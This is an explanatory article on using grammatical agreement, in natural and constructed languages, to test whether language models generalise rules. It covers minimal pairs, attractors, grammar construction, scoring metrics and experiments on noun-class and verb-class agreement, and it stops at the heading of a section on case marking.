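# Grammatical agreement in constructed languages as a test of generalisation in language models

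## What agreement is and why it is used to test language models

Agreement is a grammatical rule by which one word changes form to match a feature of another. In English, the verb drops its *-s* when the noun takes one, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". Researchers use agreement to test whether a language model has learned a rule that it can apply to new words and sentences, or whether it repeats combinations from its training text. For this test, some researchers invent a language whose rules they control, called a constructed language.

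In "the dogs run", the verb has to match the noun in number, which can be singular or plural. Linguists call the noun the controller, the verb the target and number the feature. Other features include person ("I am", "she is"), gender and noun class. A word's paradigm is the full set of forms it can take. In the present tense, an English verb has a very small paradigm ("run", "runs"), while a Latin verb has six forms, one for each combination of three persons and two numbers.

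The *Surrey Database of Agreement*, which covers fifteen languages, describes agreement as grammatical information in the "wrong place". In "the dogs run", for example, the verb form shows that there is more than one dog, which is information about the dogs rather than the running. Speakers cannot always work out the right form from meaning. In *Agreement*, Corbett gives the example of "scissors", which takes a plural verb although many linguists see no reason for this in its meaning. He also gives the example of the Russian word for "lamp", which is grammatically feminine although nothing about a lamp is female.

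Swahili has far more agreement than English. Its nouns fall into 18 classes, which depend partly on meaning and partly on number, and verbs and adjectives carry a prefix that matches the class of their noun. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tested models on sentences such as *Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu*, "The houses of these old scientists are red". "Houses" belongs to class 10, so "red" takes the form *nyekundu*. But "scientists", "these" and "old" are all in class 2 and come shortly before "red" in the Swahili sentence. Matching "red" to them would produce the incorrect form *wekundu*. A word like "scientists", which is near the target ("red") and has the wrong feature value, is called an attractor. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the attractor is "cabinet".

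Agreement makes a good test because the form of the verb depends on the structure of the sentence, not the order of the words. Any number of words can come between the controller and the target, including attractors such as "friends" in "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". Agreement also usually has one right answer, so a computer can mark it.

### From probabilities to a test

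A language model takes the first words of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. As Linzen and Baroni (2020) explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, training repeats this over a large body of text. Each time, it slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next word a higher probability. The nouns and subjects aren't labelled, so a model can learn about agreement only because agreement helps to predict words.

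A minimal pair turns these probabilities into a test. It consists of two sentences that differ in one point, which makes one grammatical and the other not: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a model the opening words and checked whether

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

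The model gets a pair right if the inequality holds. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Other researchers compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

Agreement tests compare two sentences because the probability of a single sentence does not show whether it is grammatical. Long sentences and sentences with rare words have low probabilities even when they are grammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, note that no probability cut-off could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because there are infinitely many grammatical sentences and they cannot all lie above it. The two sentences in a minimal pair share most of what makes them improbable, such as their length and most of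 their words, so these effects cancel out. The two verb forms can still differ in frequency, so a fair test needs both singular and plural subjects.

### Memorised pairs, shortcuts and rules

A model may give "the author laughs" a higher probability than "the author laugh" simply because "author laughs" appeared in its training text. Marvin and Linzen included a 5-gram model, which predicts words from counts of sequences of up to five words in its training text. On sentences as short as this one, it was only 79% accurate, even though the noun and verb are next to each other. Some of the noun–verb pairs never occurred in its 90 million words of Wikipedia, and for those it fell back on whichever verb form was more common.

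A shortcut works on more sentences than a memorised pair does. "Agree with the nearest noun" requires only that the model can tell singular nouns from plural ones, and in English it usually gives the right answer because the subject tends to come right before the verb. Linzen and colleagues tested how well a model could do without syntax by training a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order. It chose the wrong number for the verb in just 4.2% of cases. A model could therefore score 95% on ordinary sentences with hardly any grasp of sentence structure. But the nearest-noun shortcut always fails on "the keys to the cabinet". Shortcuts can also rely on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not.

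A rule finds the subject, whatever stands in between, and matches its feature on the verb. It covers nouns and verbs that have never occurred together, and it covers new words too, as long as something gives away the feature. An English speaker who has just heard of "three blickets" will say "the blickets near the lamp are broken", with no stored pair to draw on and a singular noun in the way. Memorised pairs and the nearest-noun shortcut both break down on that sentence. (Whether a model that passes such tests has grammatical competence in the sense in which a speaker has it is a further dispute.)

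### From Elman's grammar to templates

The first well-known experiment used a constructed language. For *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) wrote a small grammar with a vocabulary of 23 items and trained a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running state, to predict the next word. Each word was an arbitrary code, so the code for "boys" didn't show that it was plural or related to "boy". The network failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and then raised the share with relative clauses to 25, 50 and finally 75%, though later researchers questioned some of his conclusions on this point.

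After "boys who Mary chases", Elman's trained network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and not with "Mary". In sentences the network had never seen, such as "boys who boys chase chase boy", Elman could track in its internal state whether the subject was singular or plural through the relative clause until the main verb. The network's internal record of how deeply clauses were nested became unreliable after about three levels. Because Elman generated the sentences himself, he could calculate how likely each next word was at every point, which nobody can do exactly for English, and compare the network's predictions with those probabilities. Their average similarity was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

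Linzen and colleagues studied the same question in real text, using about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with added mechanisms that control what it keeps in memory, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases overall and in 17.6% when four attractors intervened, where the nouns-only network erred in up to 84%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word erred in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement.

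Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained better-tuned LSTMs on next-word prediction alone, in four languages, and got good results on sentences with at least three words between controller and target. To stop the models from relying on meaning, as they could in the barking dogs example, they kept the grammar of their test sentences but replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

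| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

The LSTM's accuracy fell by between 7 and 14 points when the sentences were made meaningless, but it still did far better than the 5-gram model. Neither stored word sequences nor plausibility can explain that result. However, the English figures are based on only 41 original sentences, and the random replacements were ordinary words whose grammatical number the network could have learned elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the networks handled new combinations of words, but it does not test whether they could handle new words.

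Hard sentences are rare in existing text, so Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 English sentence pairs from templates, which are in effect small context-free grammars (sets of rewriting rules). Their LSTM scored 94% on sentences like "the author laughs" and 57% when a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb. It scored 50% when an object relative clause came between them, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", while people scored 85%.

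The LSTM's errors followed a pattern, even though a score of 50% is what guessing would produce. On one version of these sentences, it was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% of the time when the subject was plural and the noun in the clause was singular. It tended to choose singular verbs and to match the verb to the noun in the clause instead of the subject. Accuracy on the simplest sentences also varied by verb, from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims", which Marvin and Linzen would not expect from a fully abstract rule.

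### MultiBLiMP and the problem of exposure

Tests on natural languages have since become much broader. *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026), contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A program takes sentences that linguists have annotated, finds the subject and the verb, and swaps in a verb form with the wrong number, person or gender. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so the altered sentence may also be correct. The program therefore has to check from usage whether a language enforces each kind of agreement.

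Jumelet and colleagues ran 42 models on the pairs. The largest models they tested from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families did best, both averaging 90.2%. They scored about 98% on the most common tenth of the languages, and 81% and 78% on the least common 60%. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama 3 average from 86.9% to 90.2%, with a statistically significant gain in 48 languages and a significant loss in none. Stronger models are now available, so the exact scores will date. The more interesting finding is that accuracy rises with model size and the amount of each language in the training data.

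Even that second factor is an estimate, because most developers do not publish their training text. Jumelet and colleagues instead used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They also tested Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language, from a similar amount of text where enough existed. For Goldfish, accuracy did not rise with how common the language was. The small models were significantly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 of 70 languages and less accurate in 7. This suggests that much of the gap between languages comes from how much text the models saw in each language and not from the grammars, although data quality or the difficulty of fitting many languages into one model could also contribute. Jumelet and colleagues call for research with "better control over the training data".

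Without that control, both high and low scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores 99% in English was trained on an enormous number of English noun–verb pairs, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. The models that Kryvosheieva and Levy tested in 2024, now well out of date, averaged 50.4% on Swahili noun classes, which is chance, against 74.1% on Basque verbs. Perhaps eighteen classes are hard to learn, or perhaps the models were trained on too little Swahili. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations, because they cannot reduce the number of classes in Swahili or increase the amount of Swahili on the web.

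With a constructed language, an experimenter can control both the grammar and the training data. Invented words don't appear in existing training data. The experimenter can increase the number of classes while keeping the amount of text fixed, or the reverse, and can keep chosen noun–verb pairs out of training and use them for the test. Experimenters have the most control when they train a network from scratch on the invented language, as Elman did, and less when they put the rules in the prompt of a model that is already trained. The invented words are new to such a model, but its training data included agreement in English, Russian and dozens of other languages. A good score then shows that the model can apply a stated rule to new forms, but not whether it could have worked out agreement without that background.

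## How an agreement language is built, measured and scored

To build an agreement language, an experimenter invents words, decides which forms go together, and writes a grammar that produces only sentences with correct agreement. A program then generates as many sentences as the experiment needs. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, used this method to test whether networks learn some word orders more easily than others. In their artificial languages, verbs agree with their subjects in number. A smaller example, not taken from a published study, can show the steps and add noun classes.

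### Words, classes and endings

The experimenter first invents some stems. Let *telk-*, *sarn-* and *vup-* be noun stems and *dask-* a verb stem meaning "sleep". White and Cotterell took their nouns, verbs and adjectives from a list of pseudowords, which sound like English but mean nothing, and added English endings. They made up a plural ending for past-tense verbs because English has none. In one of their sentences, the subject is *fusbenders* and the plural past-tense verb is *strovokicizeda*.

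The next step is to assign each noun to a class. Here *telk-* is in class A, and *sarn-* and *vup-* are in class B. Nouns end in *-o* in the singular and *-i* in the plural. The verb's ending depends on both the class and the number of its subject:

| Subject | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | *daskem* | *daskur* |
| Class B | *daskot* | *daskin* |

"The telk sleeps" is therefore *telko daskem*. With *ne* for "near", "the telks near the sarn sleep" is *telki ne sarno daskur*. The attractor is *sarno*, and a model that matched the verb to it would produce *daskot*.

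Nothing about the stem *telk-* shows that it belongs to class A, so a model can learn this only from the verbs that occur with it. A test with a new noun would therefore be unfair unless the experimenter marks the class on the noun or shows the model an example first. Tosolini and Blevins (2025), in *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, gave different classes of verbs different endings. When they asked models to choose between the endings of two classes for a verb that was not in the training data, the models could only guess.

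It also matters whether the model's input includes the spelling of words. *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026) used networks that received each word form as a single unit, as Elman's did. The input to such a network doesn't show that *daskem* and *daskur* share a stem, so the network has to learn from their contexts that they are related.

### Writing the grammar

Each rule of a context-free grammar rewrites one symbol as a sequence of symbols or words, whatever surrounds it. This creates a difficulty for agreement, because a rule that rewrites the verb cannot depend on what the subject is. The usual solution is to write the feature into the symbol. White and Cotterell marked their symbols with number, so that a singular subject combines only with a singular verb phrase. The example language has to mark class as well:

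```
TEXT → S                  S    → NP-k V-k
TEXT → PP S               NP-k → N-k
TEXT → S ol TEXT          NP-k → N-k PP
PP   → ne ANY             ANY  → NP-k
PP   → su ANY
```

S is a clause, NP a noun phrase, N a noun, V a verb and PP a prepositional phrase. ANY is a noun phrase of any class and number, *ol* means "and", and *su* means "behind". The letter *k* stands for A-singular, A-plural, B-singular or B-plural, so each rule on the right is shorthand for four rules. The first rule, for example, never pairs a class A subject with a class B verb. Lexical rules such as N-A-plural → *telki* and V-A-plural → *daskur* then supply the words.

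A sentence grows from the top down:

```
S
NP-A-plural V-A-plural
N-A-plural PP V-A-plural
telki ne ANY V-A-plural
telki ne sarno daskur
```

The first step sets the features of both the subject and the verb, so later steps can put any number of words between them without affecting the agreement.

A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules that rewrite the same symbol add up to 1. If NP-k becomes a bare noun 70% of the time and a noun with a prepositional phrase 30% of the time, another noun comes between the subject and the verb in 30% of clauses. If the four combinations of class and number are equally common, the noun right before the verb has the wrong class or number in three quarters of those clauses. The shortcut "agree with the nearest noun" then gives the right ending in 77.5% of all clauses. If the experimenter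 lowers the 30% to 4%, the shortcut works 97% of the time. The rule probabilities therefore control how much evidence against the shortcut the training data contains.

White and Cotterell set their probabilities by hand, through trial and error. Tosolini and Blevins drew their words from a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural text.

### Held-out pairs and attractors

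White and Cotterell sampled 100,000 sentences and divided them into ten sets of 10,000. They trained a separate network on 8,000 sentences from each set and tested it on 1,000 others. A random split like this produces new test sentences, but most of the noun–verb pairs in them may have appeared in training, so a network that had memorised pairs could still do well.

To rule this out, the experimenter keeps some noun–verb pairs out of training. A language with 100 nouns and 50 verbs has 5,000 possible pairs. The experimenter might withhold 500 of them, in both singular and plural, while making sure that every noun and verb still occurs in many other pairs. The example grammar chooses nouns and verbs independently, so the simplest method is to discard any sampled sentence that contains a withheld pair.

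For each training sentence, Hobbs and McCoy chose a verb and then picked a subject from the 30 nouns, out of 40, that they allowed with that verb. They also kept the other ten nouns out of the sentence's prepositional phrases. A test sentence with one of those ten as the verb's subject therefore combined a noun and a verb that had never appeared together in a training sentence.

They treated attractors just as carefully. All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, as in "the singers by the dancers sing". Both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" therefore fitted every training sentence. Hobbs and McCoy then generated four sets of 1,000 minimal pairs:

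| | Nearest noun matches the subject | Nearest noun is an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Noun–verb pair seen in training | Any strategy can succeed | The nearest-noun shortcut fails |
| Noun–verb pair held out | Memorised pairs don't help | Neither memorised pairs nor the shortcut helps |

No single training sentence favoured the subject rule, so a network that fails on the right-hand side of this table has not failed to learn from direct evidence. The only evidence for the rule was statistical. In most versions of the language, each verb occurred with some subjects more often than with others. Failure would count more against the network if the training sentences had included attractors.

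### Counting the rules

Experimenters often report the size of a language as the number of rules in its grammar, but this number depends heavily on how they write the grammar.

Suppose that the example language has N noun stems, V verb stems and c noun classes. Let r₀ be the number of structural rules that do not involve agreement, and rₐ the number that do. The grammar repeats each of the rₐ rules for every combination of class and number, of which there are 2c. Each noun has two forms and each verb has 2c. The total is

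number of rules = r₀ + 2c·rₐ + 2N + 2c·V.

The grammar above has r₀ = 5 and rₐ = 4. With 100 nouns and 50 verbs, the totals are:

| Rules | 2 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural, without agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Structural, with agreement | 16 | 80 |
| Noun forms | 200 | 200 |
| Verb forms | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **421** | **1,285** |

The grammar has tripled in size, although the language has no new stems or sentence types. Agreement can still be described in a single statement, "the verb matches its subject". Of the 864 extra rules, 800 are verb forms and the other 64 are copies of the same four structural rules.

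Grammar writers have long known about this problem. The tutorial *Building features based on grammar* shows that a simple singular–plural distinction turns every rule of a small English grammar into two, and calls the prospect of doubling a larger grammar "very unattractive". A feature-based grammar avoids this duplication by leaving the number unspecified. In the notation taught in *Feature-based Grammars* (Blackburn and Striegnitz, 2002), a single rule requires the subject and the verb phrase to have the same number, whether singular or plural.

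In this notation, the example language needs only four structural rules with agreement, however many classes it has. If the grammar also lists stems and endings separately, with two more rules to join them, it needs 167 rules for two classes and 183 for ten, about 10% more. Both versions generate the same sentences, so rule counts from two experiments are comparable only if the experimenters used the same notation.

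The notation also affects a model that reads the grammar in its prompt. Listing whole words makes the prompt longer, but the model does not have to join stems to endings, so the longer grammar may be easier to use.

### Four things that "a larger grammar" can mean

**More words** can make a language larger while everything else stays the same. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) put grammars in a model's prompt and asked it to translate between two invented languages. They measured a grammar's size by its total number of rules. The sample grammar they print has 57 rules, 26 structural and 31 lexical. The grammars in their main experiment on size have 57, 77, 117, 837 and then up to 8,037 rules, which fits a fixed core of 37 rules plus 20, 40, 80, 800 and up to 8,000 content words. The largest grammar is 141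 times the size of the smallest but appears to be the same grammar with a longer dictionary.

Adding noun classes can give each verb more forms. In the example language, going from two noun classes to ten takes each verb from four forms to twenty. Tosolini and Blevins instead varied the number of verb classes, from 1 to 64, while keeping the number of verbs at 2,000. This raised the number of endings in the language from 6 to 384, but each verb belonged to only one class, so it still had six forms. The difficulty was learning which set of six endings each verb used.

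Adding relative clauses or objects to the example language would introduce new kinds of phrase, and so more structural rules. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated grammars at random and counted structural and lexical rules separately to compare the effects of the two.

**Longer sentences.** The 421 rules of the example language already allow sentences of any length, because a prepositional phrase can contain a noun with its own prepositional phrase. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) trained networks on sentences of three to eight words and tested them on longer ones with the same vocabulary and word-order rules. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. In subject–object–verb languages, the average perplexity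 of their LSTMs rose from 38.7 on short sentences to 131.9 on sentences of 11 to 20 words.

Adding noun classes can also reduce how often each verb form appears in the training text. With 10,000 training clauses and 50 equally common verbs, each verb form in the example language appears about 50 times if there are two noun classes, but only about 10 times if there are ten. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the extra classes or having fewer examples of each form. To find out which, an experimenter can also train a model on the ten-class language with five times as much text.

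### Scoring a single wrong ending

Suppose that the right sentence is *su vupo telki ne sarno daskur*, "behind the vup, the telks near the sarn sleep". A model gets everything right except the last two letters and chooses *daskot*, which agrees with *sarno*. The score for this error depends on the method:

| Method | What the model has to do | Score for this error | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
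| Minimal pair | Give the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one | 0 | 50% |
| Yes/no recognition | Say whether a sentence is grammatical | 0 | 50% |
| Exact match | Produce the whole sentence | 0 | Near 0 |
| Bag of words | Produce the right words in any order | 0 | Near 0 |
| BLEU | Produce the sentence, with credit for shared word sequences | 0.76 | No fixed level |
| chrF++ | Produce the sentence, with credit for shared character and word sequences | 0.88 | No fixed level, but above 0 |

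With minimal pairs, a poor score is easy to trace to agreement, and chance stays at 50% regardless of the number of classes. But a language with ten classes has 19 wrong endings for every right one, and a minimal pair tests only one of them. A model could give *daskur* a higher probability than *daskot* and still give some other wrong form the highest probability. The experimenter also has to decide which kind of error to test. Tosolini and Blevins ran one test with the wrong person or number and another with an ending from the wrong verb class.

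Yes/no recognition suits models that answer questions in words, but a preference for one answer can distort the results. A model that always answers "yes" gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong. For *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of sentence, which gives such a model 50%. The ungrammatical sentences in *RELIC* are random strings of words, so most would contain many errors, whereas a test of agreement needs sentences whose only error is a wrong ending.

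Exact match is the strictest method. Guessing a whole sentence is practically impossible, but a model that knows everything except the verb's ending could still guess the ending. It would be right 25% of the time with two classes and 5% of the time with ten, so its score would fall as classes were added, even though it knew nothing about agreement in either case. Scores also fall as sentences get longer. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time, independently of the others, gets 89% of six-word sentences completely right but only 55% of thirty-word sentences.

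Exact match also requires a single right answer. In one condition, Petty and colleagues had models translate from a language without verb agreement into one with it, so each verb in the first language corresponded to several forms in the second. They accepted any of those forms, even though the subject usually showed which one was right, so the score in that condition does not test agreement.

Bag of words helps to separate vocabulary errors from word-order errors. With the 57-rule grammar, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced the exact translation only 5% of the time but the right set of words 80% of the time. Bag of words gives no credit for *daskot* in place of *daskur*, but it can miss an agreement error when a sentence has two verbs. For example, "The telks sleep and the sarn sleeps" is *telki daskur ol sarno daskot*. If a model swaps the two verb forms, both are wrong, but the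 sentence still gets full marks because it contains the right words.

BLEU and chrF++ come from machine translation, where a sentence can have many good translations and partial credit makes sense. BLEU looks at the single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four words in the model's output, and calculates what share of each also occurs in the right answer. With *daskot* at the end of the six-word sentence, those shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and BLEU is its fourth root:

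BLEU = (5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) = (1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76.

BLEU's penalty for short outputs does not apply here. The score depends on where the error is. If the verb were the third word, the wrong form would fall inside every four-word sequence, and BLEU would be 0 unless the program adjusted for zeros.

chrF++ compares sequences of up to six characters as well as single words and pairs. It combines precision P, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the right answer, with recall R, the share of the right answer's sequences that occur in the output:

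chrF++ = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R), with β = 2 to give recall more weight.

The two sentences have the same length, so P and R are equal and the score is the average share, 0.88. If the model had instead used the wrong verb with the right ending, *frenur* for *daskur*, BLEU would still be 0.76, but chrF++ would also drop to 0.76. chrF++ penalises the agreement error less than the wrong verb because the agreement error affects fewer letters. That may be reasonable for a translator, but a test of agreement should penalise the agreement error more.

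A chrF++ score above zero can also mean very little. The smallest model Petty and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, never produced the right set of words in their main experiment but still scored about 0.11. They found that both BLEU and chrF++ overestimated exact-match accuracy, often by more as the task got harder.

Perplexity has a different weakness because it averages over every word. White and Cotterell scored their networks with it and found that LSTMs did about equally well on all the word orders, whereas transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, did better on some than on others. Their language includes agreement, but verb endings are only a small part of what the networks had to predict. The results are therefore much better evidence about word order than about whether the networks learned to make verbs agree.

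### Generated languages and altered text

Experimenters can alter natural text instead of generating a language from a grammar. White and Cotterell describe how Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen made versions of English with different word orders and case systems, including one in which the verb agrees with its object. Altered text keeps much of what a small grammar leaves out, such as meaning, unusual constructions and realistic word frequencies.

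Altering existing text gives researchers less control over the data, because a program has to find the subject and the verb before it can change their agreement, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) changed the word order of English and Japanese text and had people check the results. In English, the precision of the changes was lowest for the verb "to be" and its complement (59%) and highest for auxiliary verbs (96%), although the checkers gave the altered sentences average ratings of at least 4.3 out of 5. In an agreement experiment, such mistakes would put wrong endings in the training data, so a model that made errors might have learned them from the text.

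Altered text also keeps features of the original language that the experimenter did not mean to test. White and Cotterell point out that Ravfogel and colleagues left the order of words within English phrases unchanged, which might have favoured English-like sentences. White and Cotterell avoided this by generating 64 languages from one grammar. They used six switches, each reversing the order of one kind of phrase, and applied every combination to the same sentences. The resulting texts differ only in word order, so any difference in scores must come from it.

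But White and Cotterell's grammar has no object relative clauses, such as "the farmer that the parents love", as El-Naggar and colleagues note. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM fell to 50% accuracy on sentences with these clauses, so a network could do very well on White and Cotterell's language without being given one of the hardest known tests of agreement. El-Naggar and colleagues added these clauses to their own languages but left out agreement. Hopkins warns more generally, in *Towards More Natural Artificial Languages*, that artificial languages may lead to inaccurate conclusions if they are too unlike natural ones.

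An experimenter can make a generated language more realistic one feature at a time. In natural languages, for example, some subjects are much more likely than others to occur with a given verb, such as "dog" rather than "potato" with "bark". Hobbs and McCoy built this tendency into their language and varied its strength while keeping the vocabulary and sentence types the same. Varying it in altered English would be very hard, because the existing text already determines which subjects are likely to occur with "bark".

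## What models learn when trained on an artificial language with agreement

Networks trained from scratch on an artificial language can learn to make a verb agree with its subject, even when no single training sentence shows that the subject determines the verb's form. Whether they learn this depends on both the grammar and the statistics of the training sentences.

### Which noun the verb agrees with

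Hobbs and McCoy gave all the nouns in a training sentence the same number and changed only how predictable each verb's subject was. They ranked the 30 nouns that they allowed with each verb and gave the noun at rank r a probability proportional to

1/r^α.

If α is 0, all 30 nouns are equally likely. As α rises, each verb occurs more often with its favourite subject, such as "singer" with "sings". By this formula, the favourite accounts for 3% of a verb's subjects at α = 0, 41% at α = 1.4 and 83% at α = 3. Hobbs and McCoy drew the nouns in prepositional phrases from the same 30 nouns with equal probability, whatever the value of α.

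The vocabulary had 40 noun stems and 40 verb stems, each with a singular and a plural form. For each of 31 values of α from 0 to 3, Hobbs and McCoy trained ten small transformers, each with two layers and about 1.6 million parameters. They also trained ten on an extreme version in which each verb had only one subject. Every network had its own set of 12,000 sentences and made four passes through the 9,600 used for training.

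All the test sentences had three nouns, as in "by the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". When there were attractors, both of the other nouns had the wrong number, so "agree with the first noun" failed as well as "agree with the nearest noun". The accuracy of the networks depended on α as follows:

| Test sentences | α near 0 | α about 1.4 | α near 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair seen in training, no attractors | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
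| Held-out pair, no attractors | High | High, but starting to fall | Lower |
| Pair seen in training, attractors | Poor | High | Close to 100% |
| Held-out pair, attractors | Poor | Nearly perfect | Poor |

Only the networks with moderately predictable subjects did well on the bottom row, where neither memorised pairs nor the shortcuts help.

When nouns and verbs are paired very freely, the network performs worse because it cannot identify the subject. At α = 0, "singer" and "dancer" are equally likely to occur with "sings", both as its subject and in a prepositional phrase. Nothing in the sentence "by the dancer the singer sings" then suggests that the verb belongs with "singer".

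Very fixed pairings of nouns and verbs have the opposite problem. If "sings" nearly always goes with "singer", a network can easily learn which position matters, but it can also predict the verb from that one noun. Training then does little to make it group "singer" and "driver" together as singular nouns, and without that group it has no basis for choosing the right form when "driver" appears with a new verb.

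At α = 1.4, the favourite subject is common enough to reveal the right position, and the other 29 nouns are common enough to make memorising individual pairs a poor strategy. In what Hobbs and McCoy call collocational bootstrapping, the network learns which positions are related from words that often occur together, then applies this to other words in those positions. This is an interpretation of the scores, because they did not look for these steps inside the networks.

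The result is strong evidence that the network didn't just memorise pairs, but weaker evidence that it learned a general notion of "subject". The test sentences had the same structure as one of the four sentence types in training. A network could have passed by matching the verb to the noun that doesn't follow "by" or "near". That rule gives the right answer throughout this language but would fail on "the farmer that the parents love swims".

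Hobbs and McCoy also measured α in real speech to children. From about 4.7 million English utterances, they took the subjects of the 100 most frequent verbs and found that α = 1.43 fitted them best. This is strikingly close to 1.4, but they don't draw strong conclusions from it. Real speech has a much larger vocabulary, and it includes some sentences that show directly which noun the verb agrees with. Children still make errors with attractors, so a favourable α is not enough on its own.

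### More verb classes and new verbs

Hobbs and McCoy used the same number of word forms throughout. Tosolini and Blevins varied the number of forms by using 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 or 64 verb classes. Each class had its own six endings, one for each combination of person and number. The vocabulary always contained 4,000 nouns, 2,000 verbs, 2,000 adjectives, a few pronouns and prepositions, and a determiner.

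They made ten languages for each number of classes and trained the small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million sentences of each. Half of the networks started from random weights and half from weights that OpenAI had already trained on English. This came to 800 models, which Tosolini and Blevins tested on sets of 5,000 minimal pairs:

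| Error in the wrong sentence | Verb in the training data | Verb not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or number | At least 97.5% with a million sentences | Lower, with a wider gap when there are more classes |
| Ending from another verb class | Rises with more data, highest with 32 or 64 classes | 50%, the same as guessing |

With enough text, the networks learned agreement for familiar verbs even in a language with 64 classes, far more than natural languages usually have. Starting from random weights, they averaged 76.2% after 100 sentences of a one-class language, but needed 10,000 to reach a similar score with 64 classes.

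The language with 64 classes needed a hundred times as much text, but it also has 64 times as many endings. Assuming about one verb per sentence, 100 sentences provide about 17 examples for each of 6 endings, and 10,000 sentences provide about 26 for each of 384. On this rough calculation, most of the extra text is needed because there are more forms to learn, and the matching itself may not be much harder. The comparison can't be exact, because Tosolini and Blevins increased the data tenfold at each step and made some classes much more common than others. With 64 classes, the most common has about 420 verbs and the rarest about seven.

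The number of classes is therefore confounded with how often each ending appears in training and with how well a verb stem predicts its ending. The second confound probably explains why, on familiar verbs, the networks were slightly better at choosing the right class when there were 32 or 64 classes than when there were only a few. Tosolini and Blevins suggest that this is because each ending follows fewer stems when there are more classes, so the network can be more confident about which stems and endings go together. A person would probably find 64 classes harder, because there would be far more to memorise.

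A network can also score well on familiar verbs by memorising each verb's forms, so new verbs are needed to test whether it has generalised. On new verbs, a network can only guess in the class test, but the person and number test is fair. Both endings in each pair come from the same class and occur on other verbs in the training data, so a network that had learned what the endings mean could choose between them.

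The networks were less accurate on that test than on familiar verbs, and Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the networks relied heavily on memorisation. That seems right, but accuracy on new verbs also rose with more training data. Memorised forms of other verbs can't explain this rise unless the networks applied something about those verbs' endings to the new ones.

Tosolini and Blevins also gave the networks one correct example of the new verb before testing them on it. A person who knew the language could use this example to work out the verb's class and therefore its other endings. The example didn't consistently help the networks with person and number. On the class test, networks that started from random weights stayed at 50%, while those pretrained on English reached about 68% when they had little training data.

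Tosolini and Blevins attribute the 68% to copying. In about a sixth of cases, the right form was identical to the one in the example, so a network could choose it by repetition and guess the rest. But this strategy would score only

1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 50% ≈ 58%.

Copying would have to work in more than a third of cases to reach 68%. Either more than a sixth of the forms were identical, or something else contributed. Starting from English was not an advantage overall, since the networks that did so learned the familiar verbs more slowly than the ones that started from random weights.

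These results don't necessarily conflict with the nearly perfect scores that Hobbs and McCoy found, because the two tests differ. Hobbs and McCoy tested new pairs of familiar words. Both "driver" and "hunts" had appeared many times in training, and the networks only had to put them together. The new verbs in the other experiment had stems that never appeared in training, which is a much harder test of whether the networks can apply a rule.

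### Case marking in 96 languages

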